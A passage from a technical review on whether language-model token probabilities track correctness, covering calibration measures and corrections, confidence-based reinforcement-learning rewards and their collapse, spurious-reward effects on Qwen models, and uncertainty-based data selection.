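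That finding alone is close to what calibration already implies. If a calibrated model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.2, that token should differ from the actual next token 80% of the time, and in many of those cases it may still be an acceptable wording.

The experiments with generated solutions are more informative. The model sampled only at positions in one confidence band and took the most likely token everywhere else. Sampling at the least confident positions did not improve majority-vote accuracy and hardly increased the number of different answers. Sampling where the top probability was between 0.3 and 0.6 helped most.

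They then designed decoding rules that restrict sampling by estimated correctness. One always takes the top token when its probability is below 0.3. Another, Calibrated-ε, converts each token's probability into an estimated chance of matching the reference and drops tokens whose estimate is below 5%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and a vote over 32 responses, accuracy on GSM8K was 38.6% with unrestricted sampling, 40.6% with the first rule and 47.1% with Calibrated-ε. Dropping every token with a raw probability below 5% gave 46.7%, so nearly all of Calibrated-ε's gain came from excluding unlikely tokens, and calibrating the cutoff added 0.4 points.

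These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that high-entropy tokens are the most useful ones in reinforcement learning. A policy may have the most to learn where it often goes wrong, as long as a checker shows which choices worked, but there is no checker during decoding.

### Right answers in mathematics

Ma and colleagues tested whether token probabilities predict a right final answer. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of word problems: GSM8K, the easier SVAMP, and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. They compared several kinds of confidence:

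- The average token probability, over the whole response or over the answer alone.
- Self-checking, which is the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer.
- Dropout, which compares runs with random parts of the model switched off, as Liu, Benjamin and Zador did, but only at the answer tokens.

The table shows ECE for two of the models. The last column shows ECE after the answer-token average is corrected with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to checked outcomes.

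| Model and test | Accuracy | Whole response | Answer tokens | Self-check | Dropout | Answer tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
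| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.034 |

The whole-response average had a lower ECE than the answer-token average in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Dropout did best on GSMHard for every model, but Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, which makes dropout closer to a tuned correction than to a raw signal.

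Qwen's answer-token ECE equals its error rate on each dataset: 0.042 with 4.2% of answers wrong, 0.028 with 2.8% and 0.190 with 19.0%. A constant confidence of 1 would give the same ECEs. The answer-token probabilities therefore give almost no information about which answers are right, and the ECE on GSM8K is low only because the model is usually right. Müller and colleagues warn about this weakness of ECE and plot the full distribution of scores alongside it.

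The whole-response average is also less reliable than its close match to accuracy on GSM8K suggests. Llama's average confidence on that dataset must lie between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, its ECE of 0.457 implies an average confidence of about 0.81, assuming the model was overconfident in every bin. Accuracy differs by 47 points between the two datasets but confidence changes little, so the match on GSM8K is partly luck.

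There is still some signal. When Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probability for Llama on GSM8K, right and wrong responses started out level and drew apart as the solutions went on. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured how strong it is across nine reasoning models and five datasets, 36 combinations in all:

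| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated in words | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Estimator trained on checked answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 other responses | 0.090 | 0.836 |

These AUROCs pool different questions, so even the modest 0.655 may partly reflect how hard each question is.

### Why answer tokens look so certain

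As Damani and colleagues' answer-probability baseline showed, a reasoning model has usually picked its answer before it writes it down. The probability of an answer, given only the question, is an average over all the reasoning that the model might produce:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15. By the end of each solution, the answer follows from the text before it, so the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99. Using that probability as the confidence score gives 0.99 for both answers, although the model's overall probability is 0.6 for 12 and 0.4 for 15. The uncertainty was earlier, where the solutions diverged, perhaps in the choice of equation.

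An average over the whole response gives little weight to the point of divergence. In a 300-token response where every token has a probability of 0.95, lowering one token's probability to 0.4 reduces the length-normalised score from 0.950 to 0.947.

Sampling more responses recovers the 60/40 split directly, which helps explain why agreement ranks answers much better in the table. In Müller and colleagues' main experiment, which used 685,000 long answers to scientific and mathematical questions, agreement was the only well-calibrated method of the four tested.

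Nakkiran and colleagues also measured confidence as the share of 50 responses that gave the most common answer. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident, and pretrained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer from these reasoning models was almost always right but appeared in only a modest share of the responses.

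Nakkiran and colleagues propose that pretraining can correct a miscalibrated model only if the model can predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed. Long reasoning makes this prediction hard. To test the idea, they trained small add-ons to predict each model's answer distribution from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. The add-ons don't need correct answers, so a developer could use the same test to predict calibration on unlabelled questions.

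### Correcting the probabilities

A small set of checked answers can fix calibration. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of Llama's answer-token confidence on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and Ma and colleagues found that about 50 checked examples were often enough for a large improvement. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, a simpler version of it, also helped, but usually less than isotonic regression on answer-token confidence. None of these methods makes confidence better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

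The corrections also do not always transfer to other datasets or models. A correction fitted to Llama on GSM8K lowered its ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. A correction fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same dataset by 0.458.

BaseCal needs no checked answers. The post-trained model writes a response, and its pretrained version then reads the response and assigns a probability to each token. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. Tan, Yang and colleagues compared this with the post-trained model's own average. The table gives ECE on TriviaQA, on Natural Questions (real search queries) and on the multiple-choice test MMLU:

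| Model | TriviaQA: own | BaseCal | Natural Questions: own | BaseCal | MMLU: own | BaseCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.107 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.257 | 0.039 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.047 |

Across five datasets, BaseCal's ECE was on average 43% lower than that of the best alternatives that don't use labels. A version that needs less compute avoids running the pretrained model by learning a linear map from the post-trained model's final activations to the pretrained model's. Its average ECE was 0.186, against 0.164 for the full method. The success of a linear map suggests that post-training leaves much of the calibration information in place.

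Tan, Yang and colleagues also show that answers above a given confidence threshold are more accurate with BaseCal. That would happen even if BaseCal ranked answers no better, because it gives lower scores overall, so fewer answers pass the threshold.

They did not test long reasoning, where the method seems to fail. Zollo and colleagues applied the same idea to five Qwen3 reasoning models. When the pretrained versions scored whole responses, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.34 and 0.43, worse than chance. Scoring only the answers gave 0.46 to 0.51. A likely reason is that the pretrained models had seen little text resembling these long solutions, so their probabilities reflected style more than correctness.

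Zollo and colleagues generated two responses to each unlabelled question, recorded whether they agreed, and used isotonic regression to map token probability to the chance of agreement. This correction lowered average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 and left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.647. But when they fitted it on one mathematics dataset and applied it to another, it raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.140.

### What reinforcement learning does to the link

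Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the average log-probabilities of its correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher averages. Training raised the averages for both groups and narrowed the gap between them. The gap narrowed more when entropy was penalised and less when it was rewarded, so entropy and calibration declined together.

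A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking, because the spread within each group may also shrink. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) provides better evidence on ranking. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms and compared failed and successful responses to the same questions. Failed responses had higher average entropy in all 12 trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. The other two were trained with GTPO, which had driven entropy almost to zero. A GRPO reward needs this kind of link between entropy and correctness among responses to the same question, but the comparison covers only 40 to 57 questions per model, all with at least eight right and eight wrong responses.

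Entropy did not predict which model was more accurate. The 7-billion-parameter GTPO model's entropy fell almost to zero, and it scored 71.0% on MATH500, while the GRPO model scored 71.8%. Falling entropy during training is therefore not evidence of rising accuracy.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared training methods on the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model and the same problems. Their confidence score rises as one candidate token comes to dominate the others. They first measured it before the model had written anything, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. They then averaged it over finished responses and held the vote among only the most confident 10%. The last two columns give average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

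| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote of all responses | Vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation on the model's own responses | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was less confident at the start of problems it went on to solve than of those it failed. An AUROC of 0.320 is as informative as one of 0.680 with the order reversed, but checked answers are needed to know that it should be reversed. Of the four models, this one had the most useful confidence over finished responses. More than half of its gain came from AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, and the average gain on the other three tests was 3.4 points. The losses for the fine-tuned and distilled models may partly come from counting fewer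 votes.

### Where the link fails

A model splits an answer's probability among its different wordings, as in the Canberra example. Grouping responses by meaning solves this for short answers but requires many samples.

Long factual text is harder to score because a response can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so no single probability of being right describes it. Products of token scores also shrink with length. Müller and colleagues took the claim-based token scores developed by Fadeeva and colleagues and multiplied them across whole responses, and the result was poorly calibrated. Scoring each claim separately avoids combining scores across a whole response, but the evidence for such scores is mostly about how well they rank claims, not how well calibrated they are.

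On unfamiliar subjects, a model can be wrong far more often without becoming much less confident. In Zollo and colleagues' experiments, the expected calibration error of whole-response probability was 0.102 in mathematics and 0.293 on factual questions, where the models were less accurate. But Nakkiran and colleagues found pretrained models well calibrated even on SimpleQA's obscure facts when confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers, so obscurity alone doesn't make confidence unreliable. Their theory covers only questions that resemble the training data.

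Shared misconceptions are the hardest errors to detect. If most texts repeat a false belief, a model that predicts text well should give it a high probability. More samples will repeat the error, and the pretrained model that BaseCal uses learned from the same texts. Isotonic regression can't separate such errors from well-known facts with the same confidence, so it can only lower the confidence of both. This may partly explain why agreement had an ECE of 0.037 in mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions.

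### The measurement that would settle it

A developer can test whether raw confidence is reliable for a given model and task by sampling perhaps 16 responses to each of several hundred questions, checking them all, and pairing right responses with wrong responses to the same question. The share of pairs in which the right response has the higher confidence is an AUROC that controls for question difficulty. A signal that tracks only difficulty scores 0.5. With 400 questions and one pair from each, the standard error is 0.025, so a true value of 0.55 would be just distinguishable from chance. Using more pairs per question would reduce the error.

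Questions that the model always gets wrong, including those involving shared misconceptions, provide no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. For these questions, the developer should report how often confidence was high. The developer should also run the same pairwise test on response length as a baseline, since confidence may be a proxy for length. Thresholds also need a calibration curve from the task itself, because corrections fitted on other tasks can make calibration worse.

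Yu, Li and Wu's comparison within questions comes closest to this test, but they report the ratio of average entropies, not the share of pairs in the right order. The test would also need to be repeated during training, because each stage of post-training changed the relationship between confidence and correctness. It works only on questions with known answers, so anyone who uses raw confidence to avoid needing answers has to assume that the result also holds for questions without known answers.

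## What happens when confidence is maximised

A confidence signal may rank answers accurately before training but stop doing so once a model trains on it, because the training changes both the answers and the confidence. Early results for confidence rewards were good. Researchers disagree about what happens if training continues, and whether anything can stop the decline that usually follows.

### The sharpening theorem

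He and colleagues derive the effect of a majority-vote reward from a standard objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under voting, r is 1 for responses with the most common answer and 0 for all others. If the most common answer has a share p of the probability, its share moves towards

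p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Whether the answer is right doesn't appear in the formula. Each round simply multiplies the odds of the most common answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, and β is 1:

| Round | Odds of the wrong answer | Its share | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
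| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The theorem states that the share of the initially most common answer converges to 1. It assumes that this answer keeps winning the vote, and that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the formula's value. (A real update goes only part of the way.)

The derivation also makes the current policy the new reference after each round. With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 0.64 after the first round. Fixing the reference offers little protection in practice, however, because developers use very small values of β. At β = 0.005, a common setting, a single round takes the share from 0.4 to almost exactly 1.

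He and colleagues checked the theorem by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts at each step. For each problem, the most common answer stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Even an answer the model rarely gives can therefore become almost its only answer. The first assumption is weaker in ordinary training with eight rollouts. If two answers have shares of 55% and 45%, the less common one wins the vote outright about 26% of the time, and the theorem doesn't predict which will prevail.

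### Rise, then fall

In real training, accuracy first rises above that of the model's initial majority vote, then falls far below it. Sharpening alone does not explain this, because it would make accuracy settle at the majority-vote level.

Zuo and colleagues showed that a model trained on its own votes can outperform its initial vote. A later study by He and colleagues found the same with a much larger initial vote of 1,024 responses per question, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat by 17 points after training. This can happen because training on one question also changes the model's answers to others.

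Accuracy fell in longer training runs. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once rewarding answers that matched the majority vote and once rewarding answers that matched the true answer. Early in training, the majority-vote reward did as well as or better than the true-answer reward on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The accuracy of the model trained on majority votes then fell while its reward kept rising.

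In tests of five confidence rewards, performance eventually declined under nearly every setting of the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. With the voting reward, 32 rollouts led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. More rollouts make the vote more consistent, so it reinforces the leading answer more consistently. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

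The "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described disappear during training because they depend on the wrong answers varying. Once all the responses give the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong.

He et al. test how well a model would respond to training on checked answers by finding the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from such training, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training each model on true answers. Measuring the share of correct rewards requires the true answers, although they present the test as needing no labels.

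The theorem treats each problem separately, but one network answers them all. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to this sharing. In the runs that collapsed, the network ended up giving the same answer to every input, and accuracy fell to chance. Strengthening a component that all inputs shared made collapse more likely. A bonus that discouraged the uniform answer prevented that form of collapse but not the loss of accuracy, because other shared patterns took over.

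Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, give another reason for a rise followed by a fall. In their toy model, a common wrong response has low self-certainty, a less common right one has more, and a rare wrong one has the most. Training favours each response according to its self-certainty:

| Amount of training | Common wrong response | Right response | Rare wrong response |
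|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

At first, the right response mostly replaces a less confident wrong one. Later, the rare wrong response replaces both. A test of the reward on the untrained model could miss this, because that response makes up only 1% of its samples.

### Short answers and repetition

The most confident response is often degenerate, and the form it takes depends partly on the reward. He and colleagues found three patterns.

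Rewarding the probability of the whole sequence made answers shorter and shorter. That probability shrinks with every added token, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

Rewards that average over tokens led to repetition, both with token entropy and with length-normalised log-probability. Suppose a 200-token response has an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 200 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.255 without improving the solution.

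In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained with self-certainty or majority voting as the reward declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. But self-certainty can also fail quickly. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, validation accuracy fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. Their learning rate was three times the default that He and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference.

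In one example, the model has to find the proper divisors of 284. The collapsed model computes 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but leaves 142 off its list, then checks the list repeatedly without finding the omission. Its self-certainty on this wrong response is 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the right response from an earlier checkpoint.

On programming tasks, responses became both shorter and more repetitive. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), every certainty reward cut responses from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while responses under GRPO still averaged about 5,300. Repetition under the certainty rewards increased at least seventeenfold over the same period. Averaging over tokens therefore does not always prevent short answers.

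### What the early gains consist of

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen models on the 7,500 MATH training problems with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Performance generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined. They also checked whether each answer to MATH500 was right and whether it was in the required format. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-3B:

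| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

A grader that requires the right format would report 28 more correct answers after 20 steps, but the model actually solved two fewer problems. By step 40 it solved 30 fewer than at the start. (The paper's text gives the final number of right answers as 235, which is the number of wrong ones.)

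Zhang and colleagues link both phases to words such as "but", "wait" and "since", whose frequency in this model's responses more than halved in 40 steps. Early in training, the model hesitates less and is more likely to finish within the length limit, but later it stops reconsidering its first idea. Wang and colleagues found the same kinds of words at high-entropy positions, which confidence rewards suppress. In Qwen3-4B, however, the frequency of these words hardly changed after step 20, so losing them can't explain any later decline in that model.

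Instruction-tuned models, which already follow formats well, gained little. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved clearly, while the 20% mixture and the fully instruction-tuned model hardly improved. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to initial entropy, which was 0.81 in the base model and 0.38 in the tuned one. The mixtures presumably also differ in how well they follow the format, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of entropy.

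High initial entropy also doesn't protect a model from collapse. He et al. found that base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts but collapsed sooner. Initial entropy may indicate how much a model can gain early on but not how long the gain will last.

Unlike the models that declined, Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout the runs by Zhang and colleagues, who attribute this to its extensive mathematical training. Other experiments suggest a less favourable explanation.

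### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the gains largely disappeared.

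*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama and offers two reasons for it. The first is contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The second is that the official chat template hurts the base model's performance, so a baseline measured with it understates what the model can do.

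Researchers disagree about how a random reward makes this ability usable. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Random updates could therefore favour tokens that are already likely. Critics reply that this bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, as confidence rewards do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards can make existing skills more usable even when the prompts contain only a mathematics instruction and random tokens. It found this in OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen2.5-7B, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen.

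Random rewards also improve Qwen2.5-Math, so a gain on this model is weak evidence that the reward contained information about correctness. Zuo and colleagues' best-known results come from this model. Their 36.7-point gain on MATH-500 is larger than the 21.4 points from random rewards, but the two setups differ. Only a random-reward run in the same setup would show how much the votes contributed. Switching to Qwen3 doesn't necessarily help, since *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B.

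Comparing two rewards on the same model is more informative than measuring gains over the untrained model. Results on models with no sign of contamination are also more informative, but they are mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on OLMo-2, rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as a reward based on checked answers, while Agarwal and colleagues' entropy rewards barely improved Llama.

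### Training on a small set of questions

Limiting the amount of training data can prevent collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems, but not on sets of 32 or 128. Test-time training on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 was also stable, and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME.

Their explanation is that the model can become certain about a few questions through small, local changes but needs broad changes to become certain about thousands. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

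Voting also has a natural stopping point, because a question no longer affects the model once every rollout gives the same answer. With 32 problems this happens quickly. Continuous confidence rewards have no such stopping point, because GRPO magnifies even tiny differences between them, so test-time training with them may be less safe. When Lu and colleagues tried it with Intuitor for 40 steps, accuracy on all five benchmarks was lower at the end than at the midpoint, although it usually stayed above the untrained model's. The benchmarks were also larger than AMC, so the reward may not be the only reason for the decline.

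Training can avoid collapse without correcting the model's answers. He et al. trained on each of 25 problems separately, using length-normalised log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more certain without any change in whether its greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most likely token) was correct. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

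Another test used 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, the vote was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC had improved. The model can't have improved by learning correct solutions to the training problems, so it probably learned something more general, such as the answer format. This result is useful to a developer who wants a better model, but not to someone who wants answers to those 32 problems, because the model became more certain of wrong ones.

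### Comparing confidence profiles

Lu and colleagues propose a reward that is harder to raise with a few very confident passages. In October 2026 they introduced Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), which compares how confidence is distributed within different responses:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each question, and SIF leaves out any response shorter than 550 tokens.
2. SIF sorts the tokens of each remaining response by self-certainty and averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the most certain tokens to the least certain.
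3. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
5. If all the rewards for a question are equal, SIF skips the question. Otherwise GRPO updates the policy as usual.

Suppose one response averages 40 in its five most certain windows and 10 in the other five, while another averages 20 in all ten. Intuitor would score the first higher, because its overall mean is 25. Under SIF, each response wins five windows, so neither beats the other. With eight eligible responses, at most two can earn the reward, and often none will.

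The main experiment trained three models on MATH for 115 steps. These are average accuracies over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks, in percent. For Intuitor, majority voting and checked answers, the figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation score:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
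| Majority votes | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF, final checkpoint | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| SIF, best checkpoint | 26.9 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| GRPO, checked answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF's final checkpoint beat checked-answer training on both Qwen models but not on Llama. Its largest gain over the untrained model was on Qwen2.5-Math, but random rewards can also improve that model, so the comparison with checked-answer training is more informative. Checked-answer training did only slightly better than voting on all three models, so it may have been a weak baseline. SIF also lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1% to 83.6%, while checked-answer training left it almost unchanged at 88.2%.

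The selection matters, because simpler changes to Intuitor did not prevent collapse. Randomly discarding 40% of responses left Qwen3-1.7B with a final validation accuracy of 15.1%. In one comparison of filtering rules, SIF fell from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7% at the end, while Intuitor fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

SIF was not completely stable either. Its accuracy on training batches fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, though Intuitor's fell much further, from 68.6% to 24.6%.

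Another of their experiments shows that a short run can mislead. Without the windows, SIF's rule rewards the two responses with the highest average self-certainty. Over 40 steps of test-time training, this version averaged 46.8% on five benchmarks, almost as good as the full method's 47.2%. Lu and colleagues used essentially the same reward in a longer run on MATH, where accuracy peaked at 75.9% at step 20 and fell to 6.1% by step 115. No published run of SIF exceeds 115 steps, and its developers don't claim to have proved it stable.

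### A few labelled examples as anchors

In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) present HyTuning, a training method for fields such as cybersecurity where expert solutions are scarce. They used 100 worked solutions with verified answers and 3,000 unlabelled questions. HyTuning rewards self-certainty on the unlabelled questions. On questions with a worked solution, it combines this reward with training the model to imitate the solution.

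The mix depends on whether the model's reasoning makes its own final answer more probable. HyTuning takes the increase in the answer's log-probability at each step, counts decreases as zero, and averages over the steps to get G. The confidence reward then has weight

α(1 − e^(−τG))

and imitation has the remaining weight. The constant α caps the influence of confidence, and τ sets how quickly the weight approaches that cap. Suppose the probability of the final answer goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.8 over two steps. The increases are 0.69 and 1.39, so G is 1.04. With α = 0.8 and τ = 1, confidence gets a weight of 0.52 and imitation 0.48. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 from the start and the reasoning added nothing, G would be zero and the model would only imitate the worked solution.

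Ma and colleagues acknowledge that G can also be high for a convincing but wrong argument, so they treat only low values as informative. The weighting doesn't apply to most of the unlabelled questions, where the model still trains on confidence alone. Any protection there has to come from how training on the worked solutions changes the model's shared weights.

With Qwen2.5-3B, HyTuning averaged 54.1% accuracy on three cybersecurity tests and MMLU, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor and 47.8% for imitation alone. HyTuning had an advantage because it used both sets of data, while the others each used only one. But its adaptive weights also helped, since equal fixed weights gave lower accuracy than leaving out the worked solutions.

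HyTuning's clearest benefit was in its most confident answers. On one cybersecurity test, Ma and colleagues measured the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over cutoffs up to the top 5%. This average was 28.3% for Intuitor, barely below its overall error rate of 30.0%. It was 6.8% for HyTuning, but four of HyTuning's 25 most confident answers were still wrong.

These experiments provide little evidence about preventing collapse, because Intuitor didn't collapse in them. Its accuracy rose and then levelled off when it was trained on the same unlabelled questions. HyTuning's accuracy reached a higher level, but HyTuning wasn't tested under the conditions in which confidence rewards fail. A team could also add checked answers during training, using the model's uncertainty to choose which answers to have checked.

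He and colleagues favour rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence in its own output, such as the result of running a program. They also tried having the model check its own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. The accuracy of these judgements dipped around step 200, then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Self-checking worked much better than an entropy-based reward, but a program could have checked the puzzle just as well.

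### Telling delay from prevention

A convincing test of SIF or HyTuning would start from a setup in which training with ordinary confidence rewards reliably collapses. He et al. provide one that uses a base model and at least 512 problems. The run should last well beyond 1,000 steps, use several random seeds, and report the final checkpoint. Reporting the best checkpoint instead would hide a collapse, and identifying that checkpoint requires checked answers, which these methods are supposed to do without.

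To compare methods fairly, researchers should plot accuracy against the KL divergence from the starting model as well as against the number of steps, because a method that skips most updates will take more steps to collapse. If two methods have the same accuracy at the same divergence, the one that seemed safer has only moved the model more slowly. A method that stays accurate at divergences where the other has collapsed has changed what the model learns.

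A flat accuracy curve could also mean that training has effectively stopped, as it does when every vote is unanimous. Reporting the size of the updates would reveal this. The test should include a random-reward run and at least one model family on which random rewards don't help, and it should count right answers regardless of format. If accuracy on new questions stayed level while the updates remained substantial, that would be good evidence that collapse had been prevented. It wouldn't rule out a later collapse, because in the toy model the response that eventually takes over starts at only 1%.

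## Does selection by uncertainty beat random selection?

A team that can afford to label only part of its data can choose the examples by the model's uncertainty or at random. Random selection is hard to beat. It takes no extra computation, covers the whole range of the data and doesn't depend on a good confidence estimate.

### Preference pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* provides the evidence least favourable to selection by uncertainty. In it, Oh and colleagues use newer models to compare random selection with Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which picks high-entropy prompts and response pairs with large reward gaps. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge model labels some of the response pairs, and DPO updates the policy on those pairs. Both methods get the same number of labels and 625 updates.

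The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork-Reward-V2), one trained for safety (Beaver-7B) and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the pairs also computed the policy's win rate against its starting version. As a check on general ability, Oh and colleagues measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These are five of their 27 settings, in percent and averaged over three runs:

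| Task, judge and policy | Win rate: random | Selected | Accuracy change: random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 | 64.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

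Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 settings. With GPT-5 as the judge, training on selected pairs did not improve Qwen2.5-7B.

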